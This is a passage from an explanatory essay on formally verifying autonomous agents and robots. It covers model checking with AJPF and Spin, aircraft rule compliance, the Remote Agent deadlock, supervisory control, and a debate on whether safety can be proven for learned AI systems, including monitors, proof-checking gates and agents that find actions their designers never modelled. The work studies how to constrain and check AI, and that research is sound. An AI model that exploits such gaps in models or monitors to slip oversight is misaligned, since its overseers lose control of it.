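A specification can therefore cover an agent's reasons as well as its actions, for example "always, if the robot enters the corridor, it believes that the corridor is empty". The statements can't be nested, so a specification can't cover what one robot believes about another robot's beliefs.

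AJPF saves time by treating long stretches of Java code as single steps and by recording a state only when a reasoning cycle ends. In Bordini and colleagues' test with one small agent that picks up a block, ordinary Java PathFinder took 7 minutes and visited 11,080 states, while AJPF took 4 seconds and visited 11. But because AJPF doesn't record states within a cycle, it misses a forbidden belief that an agent adopts and drops before the cycle ends, so users have to choose specifications that don't depend on such brief changes.

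Dennis and colleagues tried the system on small groups of agents. In some cases, a manager asks other agents in turn whether they can do a job. With three agents bidding for a single job, the checks explored between 79 and 294 states, depending on the specification. Other cases are auctions. If three agents can bid 100, 150 and 200, the third should win unless the first two pool their money and bid 250. In the most elaborate version, an agent whose coalition loses stops trusting its partner and looks for another. Dennis and colleagues verified that the highest bidder in the auctions eventually believes it has won. Agents that form alliances and revise their trust are adapting to events, but AJPF can still explore everything they might do because a programmer wrote the rules by which they adapt.

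The number of states grew exponentially as they added agents, which is the familiar state explosion. AJPF was also slow for a different reason. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the cleaning robots in an AIL-based language and checked again that r1 at some point intends to continue checking and believes that it is checking squares:

| Model checker | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 66 seconds |
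| Java PathFinder (early version) | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

Spin checked about 5,000 states a second, whereas AJPF took more than a second per state because each step runs a lot of Java code. This slowness comes more from the tools than from the agents, and later versions of Java PathFinder were much faster. Checking time also depends on how much the environment can vary. When Bordini and colleagues fixed the garbage at two known squares, Spin's time fell to 5 seconds and Java PathFinder's to 77 seconds, nearly 900 times less than before.

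The AJPF result applies to the agent program itself, not to a separately written model that might differ from it. It still depends on the interpreter being correct. Dennis and colleagues had not proved that their version of GOAL behaves as the language's definition requires, although they thought such a proof was feasible.

### Any number of robots

When the agents are identical, engineers can sometimes avoid the explosion by using *parameterised* model checking, which proves a result for every possible number of agents. Suppose *n* robots share the corridor, and each enters only when the corridor is empty. The model needs to record only whether the depot holds no robots or some, the corridor none, one or several, and the shelf none or some. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, whatever the value of *n*. Because a robot can enter only when the corridor holds none, the corridor's recorded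 value alternates between "none" and "one", and the search never reaches "several". Every move of the full system has a counterpart in the small model, so the theorem of Clarke, Grumberg and Long implies that, for every *n*, no two robots ever meet in the corridor.

Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio applied parameterised checking to robot swarms, including their emergent behaviour, which belongs to the group and not to any single robot. This is progress, because Bordini and colleagues had thought it far from clear that anyone could deal satisfactorily with emergent behaviour, or with open systems in which any number of different agents may interact. The counting method helps when the robots follow the same known rules, but not when a newcomer joins whose program nobody has seen.

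### Checking the decisions separately

A robot's surroundings are harder to enumerate than its plans. One option is to model the agent and its surroundings together as a *hybrid automaton*, which combines discrete decisions with continuous quantities such as speed. Such models scale poorly as the decisions become more complex, according to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). The paper proposes checking the decision-making agent alone and then combining the result with a separate analysis of the continuous part.

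In the approach described in *Verifying autonomous systems*, the agent rarely sees raw sensor values. Instead, a control system tells it, for example, whether fuel has fallen below a threshold. The engineers list all the reports the agent can receive, and AJPF tries every combination of them. Ten yes/no reports give 1,024 combinations each time the agent looks, so the search is large. But because it covers every combination, the result holds however the surroundings behave, and the engineers don't have to model the world in detail.

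When the environment is this unconstrained, many desirable specifications are false. Nobody can guarantee that a satellite stays on its path, for example, because a broken fuel line may push it off. Fisher, Dennis and Webster instead verified that whenever the satellite believes it has left the path, it will form an intention to return. A failed attempt to verify a stronger property exposed a bug. If a request to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was already dealing with a problem, it could try to go to two places at once. When they allowed for thruster faults that the satellite can't repair, they still showed that it eventually either permanently believes it is on its path or has told ground control about the problem.

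Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe the general aim as showing that an agent never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad. This separates deliberate from accidental danger, as people do when they judge a pilot. The requirement is weak by itself, because an agent that never forms beliefs about danger meets it. As with the rescue robot, the accuracy of the beliefs needs separate evidence. The researchers also left out probability, and had not considered in detail agents that learn or construct new plans.

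### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The most developed case is a simulated unmanned aircraft. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues began with a basic control system written for Spin and checked it against a few of the Rules of the Air, the British regulations that pilots follow. In later work by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, a BDI agent called the Executive directs the aircraft from the airport ramp through take-off, cruise and landing, while an autopilot handles the fine control. The 23 properties to check come from the Rules of the Air and from interviews with experts about good airmanship.

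One rule requires an aircraft to turn right when another approaches head-on. In the formal version, whenever the agent believes something is approaching, it also believes its own direction is to the right. The proof therefore covers only what the agent has decided and recorded, and engineers need other evidence that the aircraft turns. Writing the rules in logic can also expose conflicts between them. Another rule requires all turns near an aerodrome to be to the left unless the pilot has been told otherwise, which seems to contradict the head-on rule if two aircraft meet there. The formal version applies the left-turn rule only to turns made for navigation, so the aircraft can still turn right to avoid the other one.

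Webster and colleagues could not use statements about beliefs alone to check the rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, because the possible sensor reports don't show how distances change over time. They therefore built a fuller model of the airspace and verified that the Executive always keeps this separation from an intruding aircraft. This result is much closer to what passengers care about than the head-on result, but it depends on how accurately the model describes flight, which they proposed testing with flight simulation.

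Model checking also influenced the design. The Executive polls its subsystems in turn, which keeps them from overwhelming it with reports and also reduces the number of states. This makes the aircraft a little less responsive, since a subsystem with something urgent to report may have to wait its turn. The checks also showed that an early version of the Executive violated one of the requirements. Webster and colleagues traced the fault, corrected it and ran the check again. They assume throughout that a remote pilot can take over at any moment.

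### When no option is acceptable

Sometimes an aircraft can't obey every rule. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended an unmanned aircraft's agent so that it can compare its available plans on ethical grounds and carry out the best. They verified that the agent behaves unethically only when no other available plan is more ethical.

Suppose the engine is failing, and the agent has one plan for landing on a road and another for landing in a field of cattle. If its ranking treats danger to people as worse than danger to animals, the agent is guaranteed not to choose the road while the field is available, though it may still harm the cattle. The guarantee does not cover options for which the agent has no plan, such as landing in a nearby lake. As with Bringsjord's codes for hospital robots, the proof shows that the agent follows the ranking, and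 people remain responsible for the ranking itself.

A related design keeps the ethical reasoning outside the agent. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, discuss a "governor" that assesses a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones before the robot acts. Here too, somebody has to decide what counts as less ethical. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged in a 2016 article on this work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, that there is no obvious way to give computers a human understanding of ethics. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argued that asking the people affected for their values would not guarantee correctness, and that some dilemmas have no agreed solution. In their view, the field still lacks a systematic way to decide which ethical properties to check.

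### Remote Agent

In May 1999, an AI system called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft. It was a much richer agent than the cleaning robots. One component made flexible plans from mission goals, another diagnosed failures and suggested remedies, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a NASA group had used Spin two years earlier to check part of the Executive.

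The group studied how tasks reserve what they need, so that one doesn't turn a camera on while another turns it off. A task first locks a property, such as "camera on", in a shared table. A background program, the daemon, compares the table with what is actually true on board and intervenes if a locked property fails. The daemon sleeps until something changes. Spin found this sequence of events:

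1. The daemon checks the table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It checks whether anything has changed in the meantime. Nothing has, so it decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a locked property fails, which sends the signal that should wake the daemon.
4. The daemon is still awake, so the signal has no effect. It then goes to sleep and misses the failure.

The remedy was to make the check and the decision to sleep a single uninterruptible step. Spin's search led the group to five errors in all, one of which only wasted work, and the developers thought that testing would probably have missed them. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. The hard part was writing the model, which took 12 person-weeks and reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines in Spin's language. The group simplified the code by judgement, without proving that the simplified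 version kept every error. Every error they found in the model was also in the Lisp code, but finding none would not have guaranteed that the Lisp code was correct.

Remote Agent took over the spacecraft on the morning of Monday, 17 May 1999, and had achieved 70% of its objectives by early Tuesday, when engineers noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two tasks in another part of the software were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same kind of error that Spin had found in the daemon, a gap between a task checking for new events and going to sleep. Testing had exposed between 100 and 200 other bugs over 18 months, but more than 300 hours of testing on a replica of the flight system had not revealed this one, because it depended on very unlikely timing. A model checker explores unlikely timings as well as likely ones, but nobody had applied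 one to that part of the code.

After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error without help from the team that had debugged it. They found a suspicious piece of code by eye, modelled it in Java and reproduced the deadlock with the first version of Java PathFinder. They had built this tool because modelling the Executive by hand in 1997 had taken so long. Dennis and colleagues later made AJPF by extending a successor of Java PathFinder.

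Neither effort required NASA to simplify Remote Agent's planning or diagnosis. The checks covered small pieces of the software that coordinates tasks, and proved nothing about whether the plans were good. To protect against bad behaviour in general, the mission relied on a single command that could switch Remote Agent off. The team wrote a fix for the deadlock, but the mission's managers chose not to send it to the spacecraft because they considered it insufficiently tested and the error very unlikely to recur. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives without the fix on the Friday.

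## Richness, unpredictability and the argument that guarantees cost them

NASA checked only small pieces of Remote Agent, whereas Bordini and colleagues checked the entire programs of their much simpler cleaning robots. Examples like these suggest that the more of an agent a guarantee covers, the simpler the agent has to be.

Some people would gladly give up guarantees for richer behaviour. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), the programmer George Hotz thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, came down to whether AIs will look more like formal systems or like "inscrutable weight matrices", the tables of numbers inside a neural network. He expected the matrices to prevail more or less for ever, and called this a good thing.

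Whether guarantees exclude rich agents depends on what "rich" means. Richness is easily confused with unpredictability, which is much less of a problem for proofs.

### Four kinds of richness

*Richness* is the range of behaviour open to an agent. An agent with an *expressive internal language* can represent more situations, and so respond to more. Green's planner could reason about a machine that was at either b or c, which STRIPS could not represent. An agent in *open surroundings* meets things its designer never listed, such as the ladder in the corridor. An agent that *learns* changes how it chooses, so the program running in June may differ from the one engineers verified in January. An agent with *open-ended output*, such as one that writes emails or software, can produce more different outputs than anyone could list, whereas the corridor robot has only a few moves.

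Different kinds of richness can occur separately. A thermostat in a family home has open surroundings but is otherwise about as simple as an agent can be. A program that teaches itself chess learns a great deal, but in a closed world of 64 squares where it seldom has more than a few dozen legal moves. An obstacle to proving properties of one kind of rich agent may therefore not arise for another.

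### Unpredictability

*Unpredictability* is an observer's inability to say in advance which trace will occur. It depends on the observer as well as the agent, since a robot's route may surprise a visitor but not the engineer who programmed it.

One source of unpredictability is random choice. If the corridor robot tosses a coin whenever it has more than one permitted move, even its designer can't say where it will be in an hour. Starting from state 1, the five-state model allows 3 traces of two moves, and the number triples with every two further moves, reaching about 3.5 billion at 40 moves. The robot and the person meet in none of them. The proof still holds unchanged because it depends on which moves the model allows, not on which one the robot picks. Conversely, a robot that drives back and forth on a fixed timetable without checking for people is predictable but unsafe.

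A system can also be hard to predict without any randomness. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram describes systems that are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that working out what they will do takes almost as many steps as the systems themselves take. His examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all change colour together according to a fixed rule. He compares three rules in which each cell has one of three colours, and its next colour depends only on the average of its own colour and its two neighbours'. Two of the rules give repetitive patterns, so a short calculation can skip ahead to a distant step. For the third, Wolfram found that one apparently has to trace every step. He notes that some formula for the outcome always exists in principle, but it provides a shortcut only if it is easy to evaluate.

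So a program a few lines long, with a known starting row, can have an outcome that nobody knows, such as the colour of the middle cell after 10³⁰ steps. We can still prove some things about the program. If its rule keeps a white cell white whenever both its neighbours are white, colour spreads by at most one cell per step, so a cell 1,000 places from the nearest coloured one stays white for at least 999 steps. By the same reasoning, a robot with a top speed of one metre per second can't reach a door 100 metres away within a minute, however complicated its decisions are.

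There may also be shortcuts to less detailed answers. ARC, a research group, tries to estimate what neural networks will do from their internal structure. According to its Matching Sampling Principle, for any architecture and degree of precision, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. In *Predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry describes a contest that ARC set up to find such estimators. Contestants get a network with 32 layers of 256 neurons and random weights, and must estimate each output neuron's average value over random inputs, with far too little computing power to get the answer by running the network repeatedly. Good estimates would make networks more predictable, but they would not be guarantees, because a network with a reassuring average can still produce a rare disastrous trace.

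*Undecidability* is a stricter limit than irreducibility, which only means that a calculation takes a long time. No procedure answers an undecidable question correctly in every case. The classic example is whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose the corridor robot runs a user's program before its first trip and sets off only if the program stops. No general method can determine, for every such program, whether the robot will ever leave the depot. The robot still enters the corridor only when the corridor is empty, so the invariant holds whatever program the user types. Guaranteeing that the robot reaches the shelf is harder, because somebody would first have to prove that this particular program stops.

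### Agents more capable than their observers

The remaining source of unpredictability is that the observer may be less able than the agent. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. To build a machine that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its every move.

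A reader commenting on a companion entry, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its computations on paper. In principle they could, but they would be running Deep Blue very slowly. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second would need over three years to reproduce one second of its computation.

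A programmer can prove that a chess program will make only legal moves without predicting which moves it will choose. One part of the program lists the legal moves, and another part picks from the list. The proof has to show that the list is correct and that the program plays only moves on it, but doesn't need to cover how the program chooses. Proving that the program will win is much harder, because that depends on how good its choices are.

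Arbital makes a similar point about an agent that designs a more capable successor. The agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will see, think or do. In the mathematical theory of such agents, those details should appear only inside quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). Formal guarantees have this form. For example, "Every move the program makes is legal" doesn't refer to any particular move, so an observer can prove it without being able to predict the program's moves.

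*Asking the Right Question* (2026) applies this to mathematical arguments that people can't follow. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and the essay's author admits they don't understand the construction well enough to comment on it. If a proof checker such as Lean verifies an argument like this, people only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. This is a smaller job, but for an agent acting in the world it may be the hardest part.

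Surprise becomes dangerous when an agent does something that the system model left out. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice knows that it won't knock over the board. The guarantee of legal moves relies on this kind of knowledge. Nobody has an equivalent of the rules of chess for a capable agent with internet access, and the agent might find a kind of action that its designers never modelled. Its open surroundings and open-ended output then threaten the guarantee. If the designers had listed every possible action, they wouldn't need to predict which one the agent would take.

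### Permissiveness

Every guarantee rules out some behaviour, and it matters how much of that behaviour was acceptable. In the 1980s the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of *supervisory control* that makes this precise. A system produces a sequence of events, and a *supervisor* watches them and can forbid only those that are *controllable*. In the corridor, it can forbid the robot's moves but not the person's.

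Let T be the set of traces that the system could produce without a supervisor, P the set that the specification accepts, and S the set that remains under supervision. The guarantee requires S ⊆ P. *Permissiveness* is how many of the acceptable traces, those in both T and P, remain in S. If two supervisors both enforce a safety property, then so does a supervisor that allows whatever either of them would allow. So when a supervisor can observe every event and the property is enforceable, there is a single best supervisor, which removes the fewest traces.

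Suppose we drop the rule that the robot enters only an empty corridor, but keep the warning light and the people who respect it. The best supervisor forbids just two moves: entering an occupied corridor from the depot and entering it from the shelf. This restores the original five-state model. Every trace the supervisor removes contains a meeting in the corridor, so the guarantee rules out no safe behaviour.

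Another supervisor might forbid the robot from moving at all. The robot then sits in the depot while the person walks in and out, which leaves one possible trace after 40 moves (1, 2, 1, 2 and so on) instead of 3.5 billion. The robot is safe but useless, which a better choice of supervisor would avoid.

If people ignore the light, however, no supervisor can do better than the useless robot. Like the runtime monitor, the supervisor can't stop the person from entering, so it has to keep the robot in the depot, which rules out the harmless trips too. Installing a gate that the supervisor can lock would make the person's entry controllable and allow those trips again, so how much behaviour a guarantee rules out can depend as much on the building as on the robot.

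Permissiveness measures only what a guarantee removes from a given system model. When Bordini and colleagues left nested terms out of AgentSpeak(F), they ruled out some robots that a programmer might otherwise have written, without blocking anything an existing robot did. This also reduces richness, but we can't see the loss by comparing traces, because nobody builds the richer agent.

### The argument

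The argument that guarantees cost richness is mostly about these unbuilt agents. It has four premises:

1. A guarantee needs a system model and a specification.
2. Tools can check only small or regular system models.
3. Rich agents have no small or regular system model.
4. The guarantee must cover the whole agent.

Therefore, a guaranteed agent is not rich.

"Regular" here means that the model has repeated structure that a proof can exploit, as when *n* identical robots share a corridor. The argument is valid. Under its premises, a guaranteed agent needs a system model of the whole agent, that model must be small or regular for anyone to check it, and rich agents have no such model. It follows that no agent is both rich and guaranteed, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

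Different kinds of richness support different premises:

| Kind of richness | Premises it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive internal language | 2 | The agent can be in many more states, perhaps infinitely many |
| Open surroundings | 1 and 3 | Nobody can list everything the agent may meet, or everything that would count as harm |
| Learning | 3 | Training produces a program that nobody designed, and it may keep changing |
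| Open-ended output | 1 and 4 | Harm can take forms that no specification mentions, and pass through parts of the agent that no proof covers |

On the second premise, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the software company Galois, describes a "deep tradeoff" in automated reasoning. Reasoning tends to be easier to automate when the mathematics is restricted and harder when it is more general. This is a good reason to expect proofs about expressive agents to take a lot of work, but they may still be worth having.

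The first premise is true almost by definition. The dispute is over whether anyone can write a model and a specification that match reality. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, getting data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world would be very difficult. This is a serious objection to a guarantee that an agent will never cause harm, but a weaker one to a guarantee that it will never send a particular command.

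The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. It is false wherever everything that matters to the specification passes through a small part of the agent that engineers can check. Deep Blue's evaluation of positions, for example, could be as complicated as its programmers liked, because a proof that its moves are legal needs to cover only the list of moves and the rule for choosing from it. Whether an agent has such a part depends on its design and on the specification.

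Unpredictability alone doesn't imply the conclusion, because none of the premises is about an observer. Deriving the conclusion from unpredictability would require a further premise, that nobody can prove anything about behaviour they can't foresee, and the coin-tossing robot is a counterexample to that premise.

### The exchange over large learned systems

Several people argued over these premises in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, which began as a chat between Yudkowsky and invited guests in September 2021 and continued in the comments when it was published on the internet forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One guest, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, saw mathematical proof as the most powerful tool for constraining intelligent systems. He wanted engineers to define limits on what an AI may do, and eventually to build hardware that runs AI software only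 after checking a proof that the software respects those limits. Checking a proof takes little computation. A 500-line program could rapidly verify all 38,000 theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, and an early AI prover could already find proofs for 56% of them.

Yudkowsky replied, "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?" He did not see how to prove a theorem implying that anything like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without being given the rules, wasn't trying to harm people. Its key parts were "enormous inscrutable floating-point vectors", long lists of numbers whose meaning nobody knew. People could prove limits on the rounding errors in those numbers, but he thought this irrelevant: "It wasn't floating-point error that was going to kill you". He thought more readable representations would not be enough either, because learned ones would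 come without explanatory comments and would not match reality exactly.

Omohundro answered with the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. Engineers would need a formal description of the robot's location and the boundary of the premises, and models of its hardware and software. He thought the physical part was fairly easy because engineers already do a less careful version of it. He was less sure how to constrain an AI's use of language. This is a good answer about the butler's location, but it doesn't show how to specify that the butler means well. AI has since become far better at finding proofs, as lean-zip illustrates. That supports Omohundro's optimism about provers but doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about the theorem.

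Omohundro also proposed starting with very conservative constraints, accepting that they would forbid some behaviour that might later turn out to be safe.

In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had been halfway through a PhD on software testing and verification before joining the AI company Anthropic, was even less convinced than Yudkowsky. He offered $1,000 for a proof he considered far easier. It concerned an EfficientNet, a standard kind of image classifier, that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. Entrants had to prove, before 2023 and without running the network, how much the probability it assigns to any digit could change when one pixel of an image changes by the smallest possible amount. Somebody replied that an upper bound can be derived quite easily from the weights. Hatfield-Dodds was willing to pay for a checkable proof, but it had to cover the rounded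 arithmetic that computers use, not ideal real numbers. He also offered to bet that nobody would prove anything comparable about a model like GPT-3 by 2040.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called this a strawman. She wanted a theory that starts from general assumptions about the world and people, such as that people are approximately rational, and explains what makes a learned system fail, rather than theorems about particular datasets. Once people could state the right theorem, they might get an AI to prove it. Another comment in the same discussion pointed out that support vector machines, an older method of machine learning, are also lists of floating-point numbers, yet researchers have a pretty good theory of how they work. According to this comment, the bigger gap is that nobody has a satisfactory model of what an agent is, or of what it means for one to be aligned with people's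 wishes. That moves the difficulty from premise 3 to premise 1.

Hatfield-Dodds apologised for being unclear and narrowed his claim. He agreed that being able to state theorems about advanced AI was necessary, though nowhere near sufficient. He still thought it hopeless to prove that something like MuZero would accept correction, and he did not trust proofs about simplified versions to carry over to large models with complex emergent behaviour. In a later talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that he likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the approaches used, but that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about", even with only a few billion of them. He also thought that after proving an AI safe relative to a model of the world, somebody would still have to show that the model matches the world.

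A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of such proposals, went further and called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce simplified models that cover everything a real system might do and are still precise enough to prove something useful. The same comment praised runtime monitoring but considered it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The corridor example suggests that monitoring is useful even then. The guarantee holds partly because a monitor keeps the robot out of an occupied corridor, and a sensor that detects people ignoring the light would warn the engineers that the guarantee no longer holds.

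One way to avoid verifying a network's weights is to replace them with code. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as Python code, and his group then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. He calls this a toy example. It shows that an agent can learn something and still have a system model, at least when what it has learned is simple enough to write down.

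Kosoy's other reply to Hatfield-Dodds was that people will probably design architectures that make proof easier, rather than try to prove things about architectures built only for capability. She suggested an AI with an untrusted part, which generates proposals by any means that work, and a rigorous part, which requires the untrusted part to prove each proposal safe before it is carried out. In the corridor, a learned planner could propose any route, and a small checker would release the motors only for a route with a valid proof. Nobody would need a model of the planner, so this design gives up premise 4. It may also give up some permissiveness, because the robot stays in the depot whenever the planner finds a good route but can't prove it safe.

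## How much harder proof gets as a system becomes more expressive

The argument that formal guarantees limit how rich a system's behaviour can be assumes that tools can check only small or regular models of systems. Theorists have good evidence for a similar claim. They have shown that slightly extending a language can make reasoning in it drastically slower, and that no general method can answer some questions about programs. But in the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved security properties of more than a hundred pieces of everyday software that were neither small nor especially regular.

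### One extra operator

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, put the theoretical case in general terms: as a language becomes more expressive, reasoning correctly in it can become dramatically harder. Their standard example comes from a paper they had published a year earlier. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied a small language called FL for describing kinds of things. It has four operators:

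| Operator | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AND | (AND person male) | A person who is male |
| ALL | (ALL child doctor) | Something all of whose children are doctors |
| SOME | (SOME child) | Something with at least one child |
| RESTR | (RESTR child male) | A child who is male, in other words a son |

A description A *subsumes* a description B if every B must be an A, whatever the world is like. For instance, "person" subsumes "person all of whose children are doctors". An agent needs to know whether one description subsumes another to apply general rules to particular cases. Each "yes" is a small guarantee, because it holds in every possible world.

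Without RESTR, a short program can always settle the question. It removes nested ANDs, merges the ALL clauses about the same relation, and then looks in B for a counterpart to each component of A. Brachman and Levesque proved that the program's answers are always right. Its running time grows with the square of the descriptions' length, so comparing descriptions ten times as long takes about a hundred times as long.

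RESTR breaks this method because it lets components of B combine. Suppose all of someone's children are rich, and all of their rich children are doctors. Then all of their children are doctors, but neither fact shows this alone, so a program that looks for a single counterpart will miss it.

RESTR also lets in reasoning by cases, although FL has no word for "or". Suppose a warehouse robot has two facts about its aisles:

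- Every aisle that holds a fragile parcel is closed.
- Every aisle whose fragile parcels are all labelled is closed.

It follows that every aisle is closed. If an aisle has a fragile parcel, the first fact applies. If it doesn't, it has no unlabelled fragile parcels, so the second fact applies. This proof needs only two cases, but others can need far more. In their 2005 lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque note that *n* either/or statements can produce 2ⁿ cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion.

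Brachman and Levesque proved that no method can test subsumption in FL in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has settled. A method is *polynomial* if its running time never exceeds some fixed power of the length of the problem. They found a polynomial method for translating any two sentences of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") into FL, so that one sentence implies the other exactly when one description subsumes the other. A polynomial method for FL would therefore also give a polynomial method for testing implication, which can exist only if P = NP.

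They called this sudden jump a "computational cliff". However, some extensions that look just as dangerous don't cause one. Brachman and Levesque added two other operators to the version without RESTR, one for "at least *n*" and one for chaining relations together. The language could then describe a person with at least two grandchildren, and subsumption stayed tractable. So how much harder proof gets depends on which operators a designer adds.

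### Moving the work to the user

Levesque and Brachman recommended leaving the computationally demanding operators out of general-purpose systems. They reasoned that such a system might serve life-or-death applications, where a good average speed is not enough and a wrong or missing answer could be disastrous.

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, objected that a restricted language only moves the hard work to its user, as they had learned from using NIKL, a system with such restrictions. If the language can't define a concept, the user has to enter it as an undefined term, and the system can't work out what falls under it. Without RESTR, for example, our robot's designer can't define "aisle with a fragile parcel" and has to invent a label and attach it to the right aisles by hand. The robot's reasoning is quick and complete only because the designer has done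 this difficult part.

Users can also write code outside the system to supply what the language lacks. Doyle and Patil pointed out that this may bring back the slow reasoning that the restriction was meant to prevent, and that each application may end up with its own improvised extensions. AgentSpeak(F) has a mild form of this problem, since its users have to write plans that keep track of their numbered parcels.

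Doyle and Patil also thought worst-case time was the wrong measure. A language can include an operator that takes a lot of computation and still be fast if people use it sparingly. However fast a system is, some task will need an answer sooner, and how long an answer is worth waiting for depends on what the user will do with it. They wanted fully expressive languages, and systems that weigh the computation an inference needs against its value and sometimes give incomplete or approximate answers.

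Only part of this advice is safe for someone who wants a formal guarantee. A verifier that sometimes returns no answer can still be sound, so it is reasonable to combine an expressive language with an incomplete verifier. Approximate answers don't give a guarantee, because they can be wrong. For example, a robot that assumes parcels are light unless told otherwise will usually be right, but it can still meet a heavy parcel it wasn't told about.

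### From quick searches to impossible ones

The difficulty of verification depends on the question as well as the system. These four problems get harder from top to bottom:

| Problem | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checking branching-time logic (CTL) | From every reachable state, the robot can still get to the shelf | Time proportional to the number of states and moves, multiplied by the length of the specification |
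| Checking linear-time logic (LTL) | If the corridor is empty again and again, the robot eventually gets to the shelf | PSPACE-complete, but the exponential part depends only on the specification |
| STRIPS planning | Some sequence of actions delivers every parcel | PSPACE-complete |
| Strategic ability with imperfect information and perfect recall | Two robots that see different things and forget nothing can together guarantee that nobody is ever trapped | Undecidable |

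PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in PSPACE.

For CTL, the checker marks the states where each part of the specification is true, starting with the smallest parts. To find the states from which the robot can reach the shelf, it marks the shelf states, then marks every state with a move to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no new states to mark. Each part of the specification needs only about one sweep through the model.

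For LTL, the checker has to follow whole traces and track which requirements are still outstanding. A specification with *n* parts can have about 2ⁿ combinations of outstanding requirements, but specifications are usually short enough for a computer to handle this. Ten parts give about a thousand combinations, whereas the number of states may be in the billions. CTL's advantage also shrinks if we measure difficulty by the length of the program instead of the number of states. Programs made of many interacting components can have exponentially many states, and checking them against CTL specifications is PSPACE-complete too.

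In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete. With *n* facts there are up to 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, for example, takes 1,048,575 moves. A planner that only has to determine whether a plan exists can save memory by guessing a halfway state and checking each half separately, reusing the same memory for both, but this may be extremely slow.

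Questions about strategic ability concern whether a group of agents could guarantee a result whatever everyone else does. If every agent sees the complete state, the standard version is about as easy to check as CTL. In 2011 Catalin Dima and Ferucio Tiplea proved that it becomes undecidable, even for a finite system model, when the agents see only parts of the state and remember everything they have seen. Roughly, one can design a game that two players with different views can keep winning only by acting out the successive steps of a computation, so they have a winning strategy only if the computation never stops.

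The undecidable question is whether any working strategy exists, and engineers do not need to answer it to verify a strategy they have chosen. Once they have written programs with limited memory for both robots, checking those programs is ordinary model checking. That question also becomes decidable if each robot chooses its moves only from what it sees at that moment, because there are then finitely many strategies and a program can try them all.

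### Rice's theorem

A much more general impossibility result applies to programs in an ordinary programming language. It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will stop. If such a program, H, existed, somebody could write a program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H can't exist.

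In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to practically everything we might want to know about a program's behaviour. Take the property of sorting every list correctly:

1. Suppose a checker D can tell, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly.
2. Take any program T and any input *i*. Write a new program that first runs T on *i*, throws away the result, and then sorts its own list by a method known to be correct.
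3. If T stops on *i*, the new program sorts every list correctly. If T runs for ever, the new program never gets as far as sorting.
4. So D's verdict on the new program reveals whether T stops on *i*. No program can always tell this, so D can't exist.

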